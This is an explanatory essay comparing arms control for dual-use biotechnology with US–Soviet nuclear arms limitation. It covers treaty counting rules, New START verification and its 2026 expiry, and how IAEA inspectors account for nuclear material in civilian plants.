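# Arms control for dual-use biotechnology, compared with the US–Soviet nuclear arms race

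## What is being compared, and what would restraint mean in each case?

Biological arms control is the attempt by states to agree not to use the life sciences for weapons, while still allowing their use in medicine, farming and industry. Writers often compare it with the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, the best-known case of two hostile governments agreeing to limit their most destructive weapons. Only governments wanted nuclear warheads, whereas biotechnology is a worldwide industry. Drug companies, universities and breweries already own much of the equipment that a biological weapons programme would use.

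### The vocabulary of restraint

Arms control means agreed limits between states on having, making or using weapons. A typical example is New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. It came into force in 2011 and expired in February 2026. Daase and Kuhn (2025), in *The Foundations of Arms Control*, write that arms control aims to make war less likely, less violent if it comes, and cheaper to prepare for. They point out that an agreement can occasionally serve those aims while letting a side build more weapons, if that restores a balance.

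Non-proliferation limits the number of states that have a weapon, however many each holds. The main example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. Five states that already had nuclear weapons kept them but promised to pursue disarmament eventually, and the other members promised never to acquire any. In 1963, President Kennedy had warned that as many as 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, including four that the treaty does not recognise as nuclear-weapon states. Daase and Kuhn credit the treaty with much of this limited spread, but add that a bargain between "haves" and "have nots" is always unequal and therefore causes disputes.

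Disarmament means eliminating a type of weapon, or moving towards that. South Africa disarmed unilaterally when it ended its nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s, becoming the first country to give up all its nuclear weapons capabilities. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972, aims to eliminate biological weapons by treaty. Every member renounces them, so the convention has no permitted owners like the five nuclear-weapon states in the NPT.

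Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a state keeps to an agreement. New START provided for on-site inspections and regular exchanges of data. Each side also used national technical means, a state's own monitoring tools, such as satellites, which check a treaty without anyone entering the other side's territory. Russia stopped sending data in 2023, but American officials still judged that it may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* (2026), they reached that judgement through national technical means, without inspections. After the treaty ended, SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, could no longer use its declarations for official figures on the two arsenals.

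This kind of evidence never provides certainty. Daase and Kuhn value it because it makes secret violations more expensive, which protects a state that keeps its word and so makes it easier to sign. They also say that transparency can be hard to distinguish from espionage. An inspector who can see enough to judge compliance may also see other things, which in a private laboratory could be worth a lot of money.

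Restraint is a broader term than any of these. It includes treaties and anything a government, company or profession chooses not to do even though no treaty forbids it.

### What a nuclear weapon needs, and what biotechnology is

Fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction, is essential for every type of nuclear explosive, from the first fission bombs to advanced thermonuclear weapons (Friess, Kütt and colleagues, *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024*). The two common kinds are highly enriched uranium and plutonium. Uranium has to pass through an enrichment plant, while plutonium forms inside reactors and has to be separated from the spent fuel in a reprocessing plant. These plants are large and costly. About 80% of US spending on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb, went on the plants that produced fissile material, and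 only about 4% went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. In 2016, Harris's *Concluding Observations* counted 15 countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants, and fewer than ten that supplied such technology and reactors to others.

Because the material is scarce, people can count it. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, publishes a running estimate. Its 2026 report, *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks*, breaks the stocks down by country and puts the world total at the beginning of 2025 at about 1,810 tonnes, made up of 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium. A similar count would probably not be useful for biology, because a small sample of a microbe, unlike plutonium, can grow into a large one.

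Civilian owners also hold some of this material, which complicates any claim that the nuclear case had no market. IPFM estimates that about 430 of the 570 tonnes of separated plutonium are not available for weapons. Britain has declared 116.8 tonnes of its plutonium as civilian and France 99.5 tonnes, while Japan, which has no nuclear weapons, owns 44.4 tonnes. All plutonium belonging to states without nuclear weapons is under safeguards, the accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts civil nuclear material to weapons. Warheads had no buyers outside government, but reactors and their fuel did, including electricity companies.

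The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023) defines biotechnology as the use of biological systems and materials to create new technologies, products and services. In practice, this means working with living organisms, or parts of them, to make products or do research. The field ranges from genetics and drug development to crop breeding and the computer analysis of biological data. Its tools are found in hospitals, teaching laboratories, universities, breweries and drug factories, and it has no single essential ingredient comparable to the fissile material in a nuclear bomb. The Australia Group, whose member states coordinate their export controls, had more than 125 pathogens and toxins and nine categories of equipment on its biological lists when Harris wrote.

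Nuclear technology began as a secret military project and was only later used in power stations, whereas doctors and farmers had used biology long before anyone recognised its potential as a weapon. Harris concludes that biology's most important stakeholders are still private: academic institutions, companies and individuals. Fukuyama draws the same contrast in *Gene Regime*, describing nuclear technology as "from the outset tightly ringed with political controls".

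Harris ranks biology as harder to govern than nuclear technology but easier than information technology, because laboratories are less common than computers. She also cautions that producing and spreading an effective biological weapon are still much harder than people generally believe.

### The fermenter

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. One example is the fermenter, a vessel in which microbes grow under controlled conditions. *Dual-Use Biological Equipment* (Shea 2004), a briefing for the US Congress, describes the use of fermenters by brewers, vaccine manufacturers, companies that extract insulin from genetically modified microbes, and firms that produce biological pesticides or enzymes for turning plant matter into fuel. A weapons programme could use one too. Fermenters range from industrial tanks with automatic temperature control to a home brewer's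 lidded plastic bucket.

Someone who finds a fermenter learns very little about what it is for, because the vessel would look much the same in a vaccine plant and in a weapons plant. The differences are the organism inside, the quantity and the purpose, and nobody can see the purpose. An enrichment plant is also dual-use, since it can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But few such plants exist, and work with nuclear material leaves traces that inspectors can detect.

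Harris, Acton and Lin compare several definitions of dual-use in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*. The European Commission counts an item as dual-use if it has both civil and military uses. In 2004 the US National Academy of Sciences focused on the user, defining the dilemma in biology as the fact that the same technology can serve human betterment or bioterrorism. A research group at the University of Maryland also included well-meant research that might cause harm by accident. The choice of definition affects policy, because a rule for items leads to export lists, a rule for users leads to background checks, and a rule that covers accidents applies to a great deal of ordinary science.

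### Three things that people call a biological arms race

In the usual sense, an arms race is a process in which countries in political conflict steadily add to their forces, each in response to what it believes the other is doing (Tulliu and Schmalberger, *Coming to Terms with Security*, 2003). The US–Soviet nuclear rivalry fits this definition well. In biology, writers have used the term for at least three situations, only one of which resembles the Cold War.

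That one is competition between state weapons programmes. A government suspects that a rival is turning disease into a weapon, and begins or expands a programme of its own. Suspicion can arise even where no such programme exists. In the 2006 article *Biotechnology and the Challenge to Arms Control*, Chyba pointed to the role of biodefence, which is research and preparation meant to protect against biological attack. A state that studies new pathogens to prepare for them may look, from abroad, as if it is preparing to use them. Militaries are open about their interest in biotechnology. *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology*, an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, cites a 2020 Chinese military textbook that called biotechnology "a brand-new territory for the expansion of national security", and a biotechnology strategy that NATO adopted in 2024. Such statements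 are weak evidence of weapons work, since armies also want vaccines and better materials. Restraint here means roughly what it meant for nuclear weapons. Governments promise not to build certain weapons, a promise the BWC already contains, and look for ways to check on each other.

Misuse by small groups is a different problem. Chyba imagined an endless contest in which hostile groups or individuals try to get around each new drug and vaccine, while a far larger body of medical researchers tries to stay ahead. He advised caution with the arms-race metaphor, because the general advance of biology, not a rival's stockpile, would be the main driver of such a contest. To keep the danger in proportion, he noted that the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and that Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese sect, failed in its biological attack on Tokyo in 1993, while infectious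 disease was killing about 14 million people a year.

Small groups do not sign treaties, so restraining them depends mostly on what governments and scientists do at home: policing, control over who can obtain dangerous organisms, oversight of the riskiest research, and disease surveillance that would catch an outbreak early. Threats of retaliation help less than they do between nuclear powers, as Harris and colleagues note, because it is hard to establish who carried out a biological attack. Measures against one threat can also worsen another. A government that expands biodefence for fear of terrorists may alarm other governments, and so feed the state rivalry that the BWC exists to prevent. To address this, Chyba judged every measure against five risks together: natural disease, state programmes, non-state groups, lone "hackers" and laboratory accidents.

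The remaining use of the phrase concerns human enhancement, meaning the alteration of people's genes to give them advantages over others, rather than weapons. In 2008 Jamie Metzl, in Democracy's *Brave New World War*, warned of a "genetic arms race" of this kind. Reynolds (2008), in *Genetic Enhancement as Mutually Assured Destruction*, quotes the core of the idea, a world where "countries or even corporations compete to generate the most competitive offspring". Metzl thought that once one country started, others would feel forced to follow, and compared this with the buildup of nuclear warheads. The worry reached Congress within months, and a House subcommittee held a hearing in June 2008. In the subtitle of the published record, *Genetics and Other Human Modification Technologies* (2008), the House Committee on Foreign Affairs asked whether the choice lay between sensible international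 regulation and "a new kind of arms race".

The logic of action and reaction may well carry over to enhancement, but the race would produce children whose parents hope they will be healthier or more able, rather than weapons. Many of the people taking part would see themselves as patients or customers. Restraint would mean rules for clinics and reproductive medicine, and a ban on biological weapons would not cover enhancement. The shared phrase can cause confusion, because Biberman and Moreno, writing for The Hastings Center in 2024, also warned of a "genetic arms race" but were referring to weapons.

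### A technology that everyone wants

The United States and the Soviet Union limited nuclear weapons that only their own governments bought and controlled, and those limits did not reduce anyone's access to medicine. In biotechnology, companies, universities and hospitals in many countries own the means of making a weapon, and most of them want to expand what they have. Poorer countries have particular reason to resist limits, because infectious disease kills far more of their people than any biological weapon has. Participants at an African meeting in 2005 declared it "illegitimate" to deal with the threat of biological weapons without also dealing with infectious disease.

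If governments ban only biological weapons, the means of making them, such as fermenters, stay legal, and other states have to judge what the owners intend. If governments limit the means, they also limit medicine and food production. Governments were able to cap nuclear arsenals, which only governments wanted, but it is unclear whether they can cap a technology that everyone wants.

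## How did the United States and the Soviet Union come to limit their nuclear weapons?

The American stockpile of nuclear warheads peaked at 31,255 in 1967, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024). The Soviet Union started later. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Russia* puts its peak at around 40,000 in 1986, though Viktor Mikhailov, Russia's atomic energy minister in the early 1990s, gave a figure of 45,000. Kristensen and Norris (2013), in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013*, calculated that the two countries had built about 97% of the more than 125,000 warheads produced worldwide since 1945.

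Both arsenals are now much smaller. In *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a tally they keep up to date, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) estimate that at the start of 2026 the American military had about 3,700 warheads and the Russian military about 4,400. Each country also had more than 1,000 retired warheads waiting for dismantlement. The world total, including retired warheads, fell from about 70,300 in 1986 to 12,187.

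Warhead numbers are a crude measure of an arsenal because warheads differ so much in power. The explosive power of the average American warhead fell from more than a megaton (the force of a million tons of TNT) to just above 200 kilotons. According to the National Academies' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997), the total explosive power of the US arsenal had been falling since the mid-1960s.

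### What each treaty counted

Most of the agreements limited missiles and their launchers, which are easier to see than warheads.

| Agreement | What it counted | Ceiling | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement (1972–1977) | Missile silos and submarine launch tubes | US: 1,054 silos, 710 tubes. USSR: 1,618 silos, 950 tubes | National technical means |
| ABM Treaty (1972–2002) | Interceptors for missile defence | 200 each, later 100 | National technical means |
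| SALT II (signed 1979, never in force) | Missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400 each, falling to 2,250 | National technical means, with agreed counting rules |
| INF Treaty (1988–2019) | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Zero | National technical means, plus inspections until 2001 |
| START I (1994–2009) | Long-range missiles and bombers, each with an assigned number of warheads | 1,600 missiles and bombers, 6,000 warheads each | Inspections, data exchange, shared flight-test data |
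| New START (2011–2026) | Missiles, bombers, launchers, and the warheads actually on each missile | 1,550 warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers each | 18 inspections a year, data exchange, national technical means |

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969 and produced two agreements, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against incoming missiles. The Interim Agreement, usually called SALT I, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Neither side could start building new silos after 1 July 1972, and either could add submarine launch tubes above a set level only by retiring older launchers.

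Launchers were practical to count because satellites could photograph them. A silo is a large, fixed structure, and a missile submarine spends years in a shipyard. According to a State Department history, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, much research had gone into ways of checking an agreement without entering the other side's territory. Under Article V of the *Interim Agreement* (1972), each side promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring and not to deliberately hide its forces. The negotiators also agreed that a silo could grow by no more than 10–15% during modernisation.

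The freeze left the Soviet Union with more launchers than the United States. However, as the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* points out, it did not cover bombers or the number of warheads. Both sides could therefore keep expanding by fitting missiles with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which allow one missile to strike several targets. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), apparently a government briefing, gives the American case for accepting the uneven numbers. The United States had no plans to build more land-based launchers, while the Soviet programme involved eight or nine new submarines a year, so most of what the freeze stopped was Soviet construction.

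SALT II set equal limits for both countries. Gerald Ford and Brezhnev had agreed the outline in Vladivostok in 1974, including a limit of 1,320 on systems with multiple warheads, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. Because satellites could not show what was inside a missile, the negotiators agreed that once a side had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type would count as having them. Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty in June 1979. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, and the US Senate never approved the treaty, although both governments broadly kept to its limits until 1986.

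The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went further and banned a whole class of missile. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Inspectors watched the destruction, and each side kept a permanent post outside a missile factory in the other's country. A total ban is simpler to check than a ceiling, because finding a single banned missile proves a violation. The INF ban also covered missiles with conventional warheads, so inspectors did not have to work out which missiles carried nuclear warheads.

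START I, signed in July 1991, was the first treaty to require deep cuts in long-range forces. It counted a set number of warheads for each type of missile, regardless of how many a particular missile carried. The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty of 2002 set a limit of 2,200 deployed warheads but had no inspections of its own.

### How New START worked

New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, counted warheads more directly. It set separate limits on warheads, on deployed missiles and bombers, and on launchers. The Federation of American Scientists describes an American land-based force of 400 deployed missiles with one warhead each, plus 50 empty silos that crews keep ready for use. Under the treaty, this force counted as 400 warheads, 400 deployed missiles and 450 launchers. The treaty included empty launchers so that neither side could keep a large reserve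 for a sudden expansion.

About half of those missiles could carry three warheads. If the United States had loaded them fully, the warhead count for the land-based force would have doubled to 800, while the other two counts would have stayed the same. Satellite images would have shown the same silos as before.

The rule for bombers was more artificial. Each bomber counted as one warhead, although it could carry 16 to 20, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Neither side normally keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers, so inspectors would have found nothing to count. Official totals were therefore lower than the number of weapons available for quick use. In its last declaration, for September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 warheads on 540 missiles and bombers. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) counts weapons stored at bomber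 bases as deployed, and estimates that Russia has about 1,796 deployed warheads.

To check the figures, each side could make ten inspections a year at bases with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, the inspectors already had a list of how many warheads each missile was supposed to carry. They chose one missile at short notice, and the hosts had to let them count its reentry vehicles, the casings that protect warheads on their way back through the atmosphere. The hosts could cover these first, so the inspectors could compare the count with the declared number but learned almost nothing about the warheads' design.

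Such spot checks meant that large-scale cheating carried a serious risk of discovery. Suppose a country secretly put extra warheads on one missile in ten, and inspectors chose ten missiles at random over a year. They would have about a 65% chance of picking at least one overloaded missile (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If only one missile in a hundred were overloaded, the chance would be about 10%. Inspectors could easily miss a handful of extra warheads, but those would hardly change the military balance.

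Other rules helped track missiles outside their silos. Every missile and bomber had its own identification mark, and Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before certain new missiles left the Votkinsk factory, so that the United States could watch by satellite.

### Why limits suited both sides

By the late 1960s, each side could retaliate even after a surprise attack on its nuclear forces (a first strike). Strategists call this ability a second-strike capability. Submarines were especially important to it because an attacker could not expect to locate all those at sea.

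Once a country can devastate an attacker even after a surprise attack, extra warheads add little security. Suppose it has 1,000 missiles and a surprise attack would destroy 90% of them. The remaining 100 could still devastate the attacker's cities. If the country builds another 1,000, 200 will survive, but the attacker already had an overwhelming reason not to strike. Under Robert McNamara, US defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, Pentagon analysts estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads reaching their targets would destroy about three quarters of Soviet industry, and that 800 would destroy hardly any more.

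Extra weapons could also make war more likely. If an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo, and each of its missiles carries only one, it uses two missiles for every one it destroys. With ten warheads on each missile, one missile could destroy five in their silos. This makes striking first look more attractive and gives each side more reason to fear the other in a crisis. Missile defences raised a similar worry, because a country that feared its retaliation might fail would want more missiles to overwhelm them. The two sides therefore limited defences and offensive missiles together in 1972.

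This reasoning explains why both countries accepted limits better than it explains why the limits were so high. Kristensen and colleagues note that no other nuclear-armed state currently sees a need for more than a few hundred warheads, yet the United States and the Soviet Union kept many thousands. Each military also planned to destroy the other's weapons, which required more warheads whenever the other side built another silo.

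The limits also placed little burden on anyone else, because only governments bought nuclear weapons. Hospitals, farms and power companies lost nothing when the two sides agreed to have fewer. The bilateral treaties did not restrict civilian reactors or their fuel, and companies could still use rockets to launch satellites.

### Who wanted to keep building?

Some groups stood to lose from limits. Missile and submarine contractors depended on new orders, weapons laboratories on new designs, and the armed services on large budgets. They fought hard on particular points, and in the United States they often got something in return for accepting a treaty.

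In 1972 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the SALT agreements on condition that Congress pay for new weapons, including a missile submarine and a bomber. In 1978 the directors of the Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories lobbied Carter against a complete ban on nuclear tests, and his negotiations for one never produced a treaty. The Soviet military protected its position through secrecy. During SALT, a Soviet general asked the Americans not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the civilians in the Soviet delegation.

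Obama faced a similar problem with New START. To win Republican votes, the administration promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads. The Senate approved the treaty 71 to 26, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022).

SALT I and New START both allowed the two countries to modernise and replace their weapons within the limits, so contractors still had plenty of work. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that America's next land-based missile, the Sentinel, is at least four years late and about 81% over its original cost estimate, and that officials dismissed apparently workable and much cheaper alternatives before approving it. As the industry's only customer, a government could limit one weapon and compensate the contractors that lost work with contracts for another.

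### Other explanations

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. The fear it caused seems to have made both governments more willing to talk, without persuading either to stop building weapons. In 1963 they set up a direct communications link and joined Britain in banning nuclear tests everywhere except underground. However, the American stockpile grew by more than 5,700 warheads between 1962 and 1967, and SALT did not begin until seven years after the crisis.

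Rough parity in missiles fits the timing better. In 1964 the Soviet Union, then far behind, turned down an American proposal to freeze missile numbers. By 1972 it had more missile silos than the United States, but the United States was ahead in fitting missiles with multiple warheads. A freeze would no longer leave the Soviet Union permanently behind, and each side had something the other wanted to limit.

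Expense mattered most for missile defence, where an attacker could add warheads more cheaply than a defender could add interceptors. The United States shut its only ABM site in 1976, months after it started operating, even though the treaty allowed it to stay open. The cost of the arms race also concerned Mikhail Gorbachev, who led the Soviet Union from 1985 and wanted to rescue a failing economy. But SALT I probably saved little money on offensive weapons, because both countries could spend on better missiles instead of more launchers.

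American satellites began photographing Soviet territory in 1960. Before that, checking an agreement would have required inspectors on the ground, whom Moscow refused to admit. Satellites made the 1972 agreements possible, and SALT I counted silos instead of warheads because satellites could photograph silos but not the warheads inside them. Satellites cannot explain why the two countries decided to negotiate, since the United States had them for nine years before the talks began.

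These explanations work best together, with the absence of a private market as a background condition. That absence cannot explain by itself when the limits came, because governments were also the only buyers during the build-up. Politics mattered too, since the deepest cuts followed Gorbachev's reforms and the end of the Cold War, when each side had much less reason to expect an attack.

### What the treaties did not achieve

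The treaties explain only part of the reduction in nuclear arsenals. The US stockpile grew from 26,516 warheads in 1972, when SALT I was signed, to 28,537 in 1974. It then halved between 1989 and September 1994, before START I came into force. Kristensen and colleagues write that officials often credit recent treaties for the fall in warhead numbers, although most of it happened in the 1990s.

Many of the weapons eliminated were short-range, which the main treaties on long-range forces did not limit. In 1991 George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw most of their short-range weapons, without a treaty or inspections. The U.S. Department of Energy reports that the United States has since cut its short-range weapons by more than 90%. A rapid improvement in relations led to cuts that two decades of negotiation had not produced.

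The agreements also barely covered warheads in storage. Kristensen and Norris point out that the agreements did not require either side to destroy warheads, and that the United States had kept nearly 20,000 plutonium cores from warheads it dismantled. A country could comply by taking a warhead off a missile and storing it in a bunker.

The two countries repeatedly argued about compliance. In the 1970s the Soviet Union complained about shelters that American crews had put over missile silos, which made the silos harder to observe. The United States accused the Soviet Union of building a radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the ABM Treaty, and in 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it did. The ABM Treaty had created a joint commission where the two sides could discuss such complaints privately.

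A later dispute ended the INF Treaty. In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia denied this and complained that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. According to Kristensen and colleagues, debris from Ukraine confirmed in early 2026 that Russia had used the 9M729 in the war there.

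Either side could also leave a treaty legally. SALT I and New START, for instance, allowed withdrawal if a government decided that "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests at risk. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 to pursue missile defence. The Congressional Research Service's catalogue *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* records that it also left Open Skies, which had allowed unarmed observation flights over member states. One withdrawal did not always end cooperation on other treaties. Russia stayed in START I and signed the 2002 reductions treaty even after the United States had announced that it would leave the ABM Treaty.

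### Since New START expired

New START was failing before it expired in February 2026. When Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, he made its return conditional on an end to American support for Ukraine, and wanted any future talks to include Britain and France. During the Cold War, the two governments had usually tried to keep nuclear negotiations separate from their other disputes.

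In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year, without inspections. The United States gave no formal answer before the treaty expired. On the day it expired, Donald Trump called for "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026). Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw then rejected the Russian offer and called New START a "bad deal".

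American officials also object to any treaty that leaves out China. Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026 and going forward", RFE/RL reported. China has about 620 warheads. The day before DiNanno spoke, its foreign ministry said it would not join disarmament talks for now because its forces were nowhere near the size of the American and Russian ones. By August, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Washington was declining talks and Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

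No legal limit now applies to either arsenal. Russia says it intends to stay within the old limits for now, and Putin has said he will reconsider in 2027. Both countries could quickly expand their deployed arsenals with warheads from storage. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia could increase its deployed warheads by up to 60%. Arming bombers would take hours or days, reloading submarines could take months, and changing the land-based missiles could take several years. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators on New START, warned senators that Russia could get ahead in such a race, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

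Most recently, on 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). It also had no timetable, and Putin said it set no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In a small sign of movement, Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it would negotiate. Trump told Fox News that a country needs only "about ten" nuclear weapons, but that large reductions would be "a hard thing" for him.

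Any new agreement would also need a way to check compliance, and the Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that the three countries will admit each other's inspectors soon. The federation suggests "cooperative technical means", in which the countries would use government or commercial satellites to count missile launchers and bombers. Satellites still cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile, so the countries would have to count much the same things as they did under the SALT agreements of the 1970s.

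## Have inspectors ever worked inside a commercial industry?

Two treaties send inspectors into civilian industry, though none of the US–Soviet treaties did. Under the NPT, IAEA inspectors check nuclear power stations and the plants that make their fuel. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which opened for signature in 1993, inspectors visit factories that make plastics, dyes and pesticides.

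An earlier attempt, in Germany after the First World War, went badly. The victors sent inspectors into a country where many of the 7,000 factories could make both military and civilian goods. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes how the inspectors were ordered to distinguish general machinery from machinery meant for weapons, and often could not. One firm, Rheinmetall, produced artillery under cover of railway work. Germany had to admit those inspectors, whereas the NPT and the CWC needed governments to agree.

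### The first plans for nuclear inspection

In early 1946, before any country had a nuclear power station, the US government asked a panel how to prevent a nuclear arms race. David Lilienthal, who had run a large government-owned power company, led the panel, which reported to a committee chaired by Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state. The panel concluded that inspection alone would fail because, if each country ran its own uranium and plutonium plants, inspectors would have to judge the intentions of rival governments.

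The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed that an international authority control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make bomb material. Countries could still do safer work, such as medical research with radioactive isotopes. This would have made the inspectors' job much simpler, because any enrichment plant outside the authority's control would have been a violation, whatever its owner said it was for.

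Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented a version of the plan to the United Nations that June, added a condition that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union, which was developing its own bomb, wanted the Americans to destroy theirs first and refused to give up its veto. The UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the Baruch Plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition kept it from going any further. Commercial interests can hardly explain the failure, since there was almost no nuclear industry to object.

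In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, Dwight Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology. The IAEA was founded in 1957 to promote that technology and check its use. Countries that bought reactors and fuel often had to accept inspection of what they bought. Suppliers could ask for this because the buyers wanted the goods.

The NPT extended inspection from particular items to whole countries. Every member without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. In return, the treaty recognises these members' right to civil nuclear energy and does not forbid enrichment or reprocessing. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states are not required to accept such safeguards, although each has volunteered some civilian plants for inspection. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and the IAEA inspects only particular items there,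 according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

### How inspectors account for nuclear material

Nuclear power stations are fairly easy to check because their fuel comes in large metal bundles that inspectors can identify and count, and the count should match the records exactly. Plants that handle uranium or plutonium as powder, liquid or gas are harder to check because nobody can measure the contents perfectly.

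At such a plant, the operator first gives the IAEA information about the design, and the agency divides the plant into areas with measuring points where material enters and leaves. The operator records every batch that crosses these boundaries. At intervals, usually of about a year, the operator also measures everything in each area, while inspectors examine the records and make measurements of their own. The difference between what the records predict and what the operator finds is called "material unaccounted for" (MUF):

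MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

If a reprocessing plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg in spent fuel and ships 950 kg, it should have 150 kg left. If the operator finds 146 kg, 4 kg is unaccounted for.

To judge how serious a gap might be, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains the chain reaction) in highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium, which would need further enrichment first. These amounts allow for losses during manufacture. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”* warns that people often mistake them for the minimum needed for a bomb.

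The missing 4 kg is half a significant quantity, but it could easily be a measurement error. Under a standard from the 1970s, the IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1% (one standard deviation) in a reprocessing plant's plutonium balance. In this example that is about 10 kg, so a theft of 8 kg could be mistaken for measurement error. If the agency accepted a false alarm one year in twenty, a thief would have to take about 33 kg, or four significant quantities, for the balance to have a 95% chance of revealing the loss. At a plant that handled only 100 kg a year, the uncertainty would be about 1 kg, and a loss of 8 kg would be obvious.

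Accounting therefore works least well at the largest commercial plants. To compensate, inspectors use cameras and seals that show whether anyone has moved material or opened a container between visits. They also check materials more often if they could be made into bomb components quickly. The IAEA estimates that a country that had prepared everything else could do this in 7–10 days with plutonium metal, but would need 3–12 months with low-enriched uranium.

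Inspectors pay particular attention to enrichment and reprocessing plants because a country that has only reactors would have to build such a plant, or obtain bomb material elsewhere, before it could make a weapon. The fuel in most power stations contains less than 5% uranium-235, too little for a bomb, and the plutonium in spent fuel is mixed with intensely radioactive waste.

### West Germany's fear of industrial spying

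In the 1960s West Germany had a growing nuclear industry that hoped to sell reactors abroad. In 1967, during the NPT negotiations, West German officials told the Americans that the Soviet Union might use IAEA inspectors to spy on Western companies' nuclear technology. But Moscow also feared a German bomb, and the officials thought inspectors could give it less reason to attack by showing that there wasn't one.

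The officials objected that inspections could expose commercial secrets. They did not suggest that an inspector in a fuel plant would learn much about West German tanks or air bases, which made the risk easier to accept.

The safeguards rules also reduced the commercial risk. Routine inspections concentrate on "strategic points", where inspectors can get the measurements they need without going through the whole plant. If one step in a process is commercially sensitive, the government can ask the IAEA to draw a boundary around it. Inspectors then measure what goes in and what comes out, without watching the step itself. This works for plutonium because any that goes in must either come out or still be inside.

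West Germany and its neighbours also kept a role for Euratom, the European nuclear organisation whose inspectors already visited their plants. In December 1967 Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civilian plants to the IAEA, which addressed the complaint that only companies in non-nuclear countries would have to accept inspectors. West Germany signed the NPT in 1969 and ratified it in 1975.

### Where nuclear inspection failed

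India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. India had promised to use the reactor peacefully, and called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". It had not joined the NPT, and the IAEA had no right to inspect the reactor, so the test was not a failure of inspection. The main nuclear exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common conditions for sales.

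Iraq's case showed that even perfect accounting of declared nuclear material cannot reveal a programme that uses undeclared material. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and before 1991 inspectors regularly checked the material it had declared. Meanwhile, it was secretly running a large enrichment programme, partly in other buildings at a site the inspectors visited. They discovered the programme's scale only after the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave them much wider powers.

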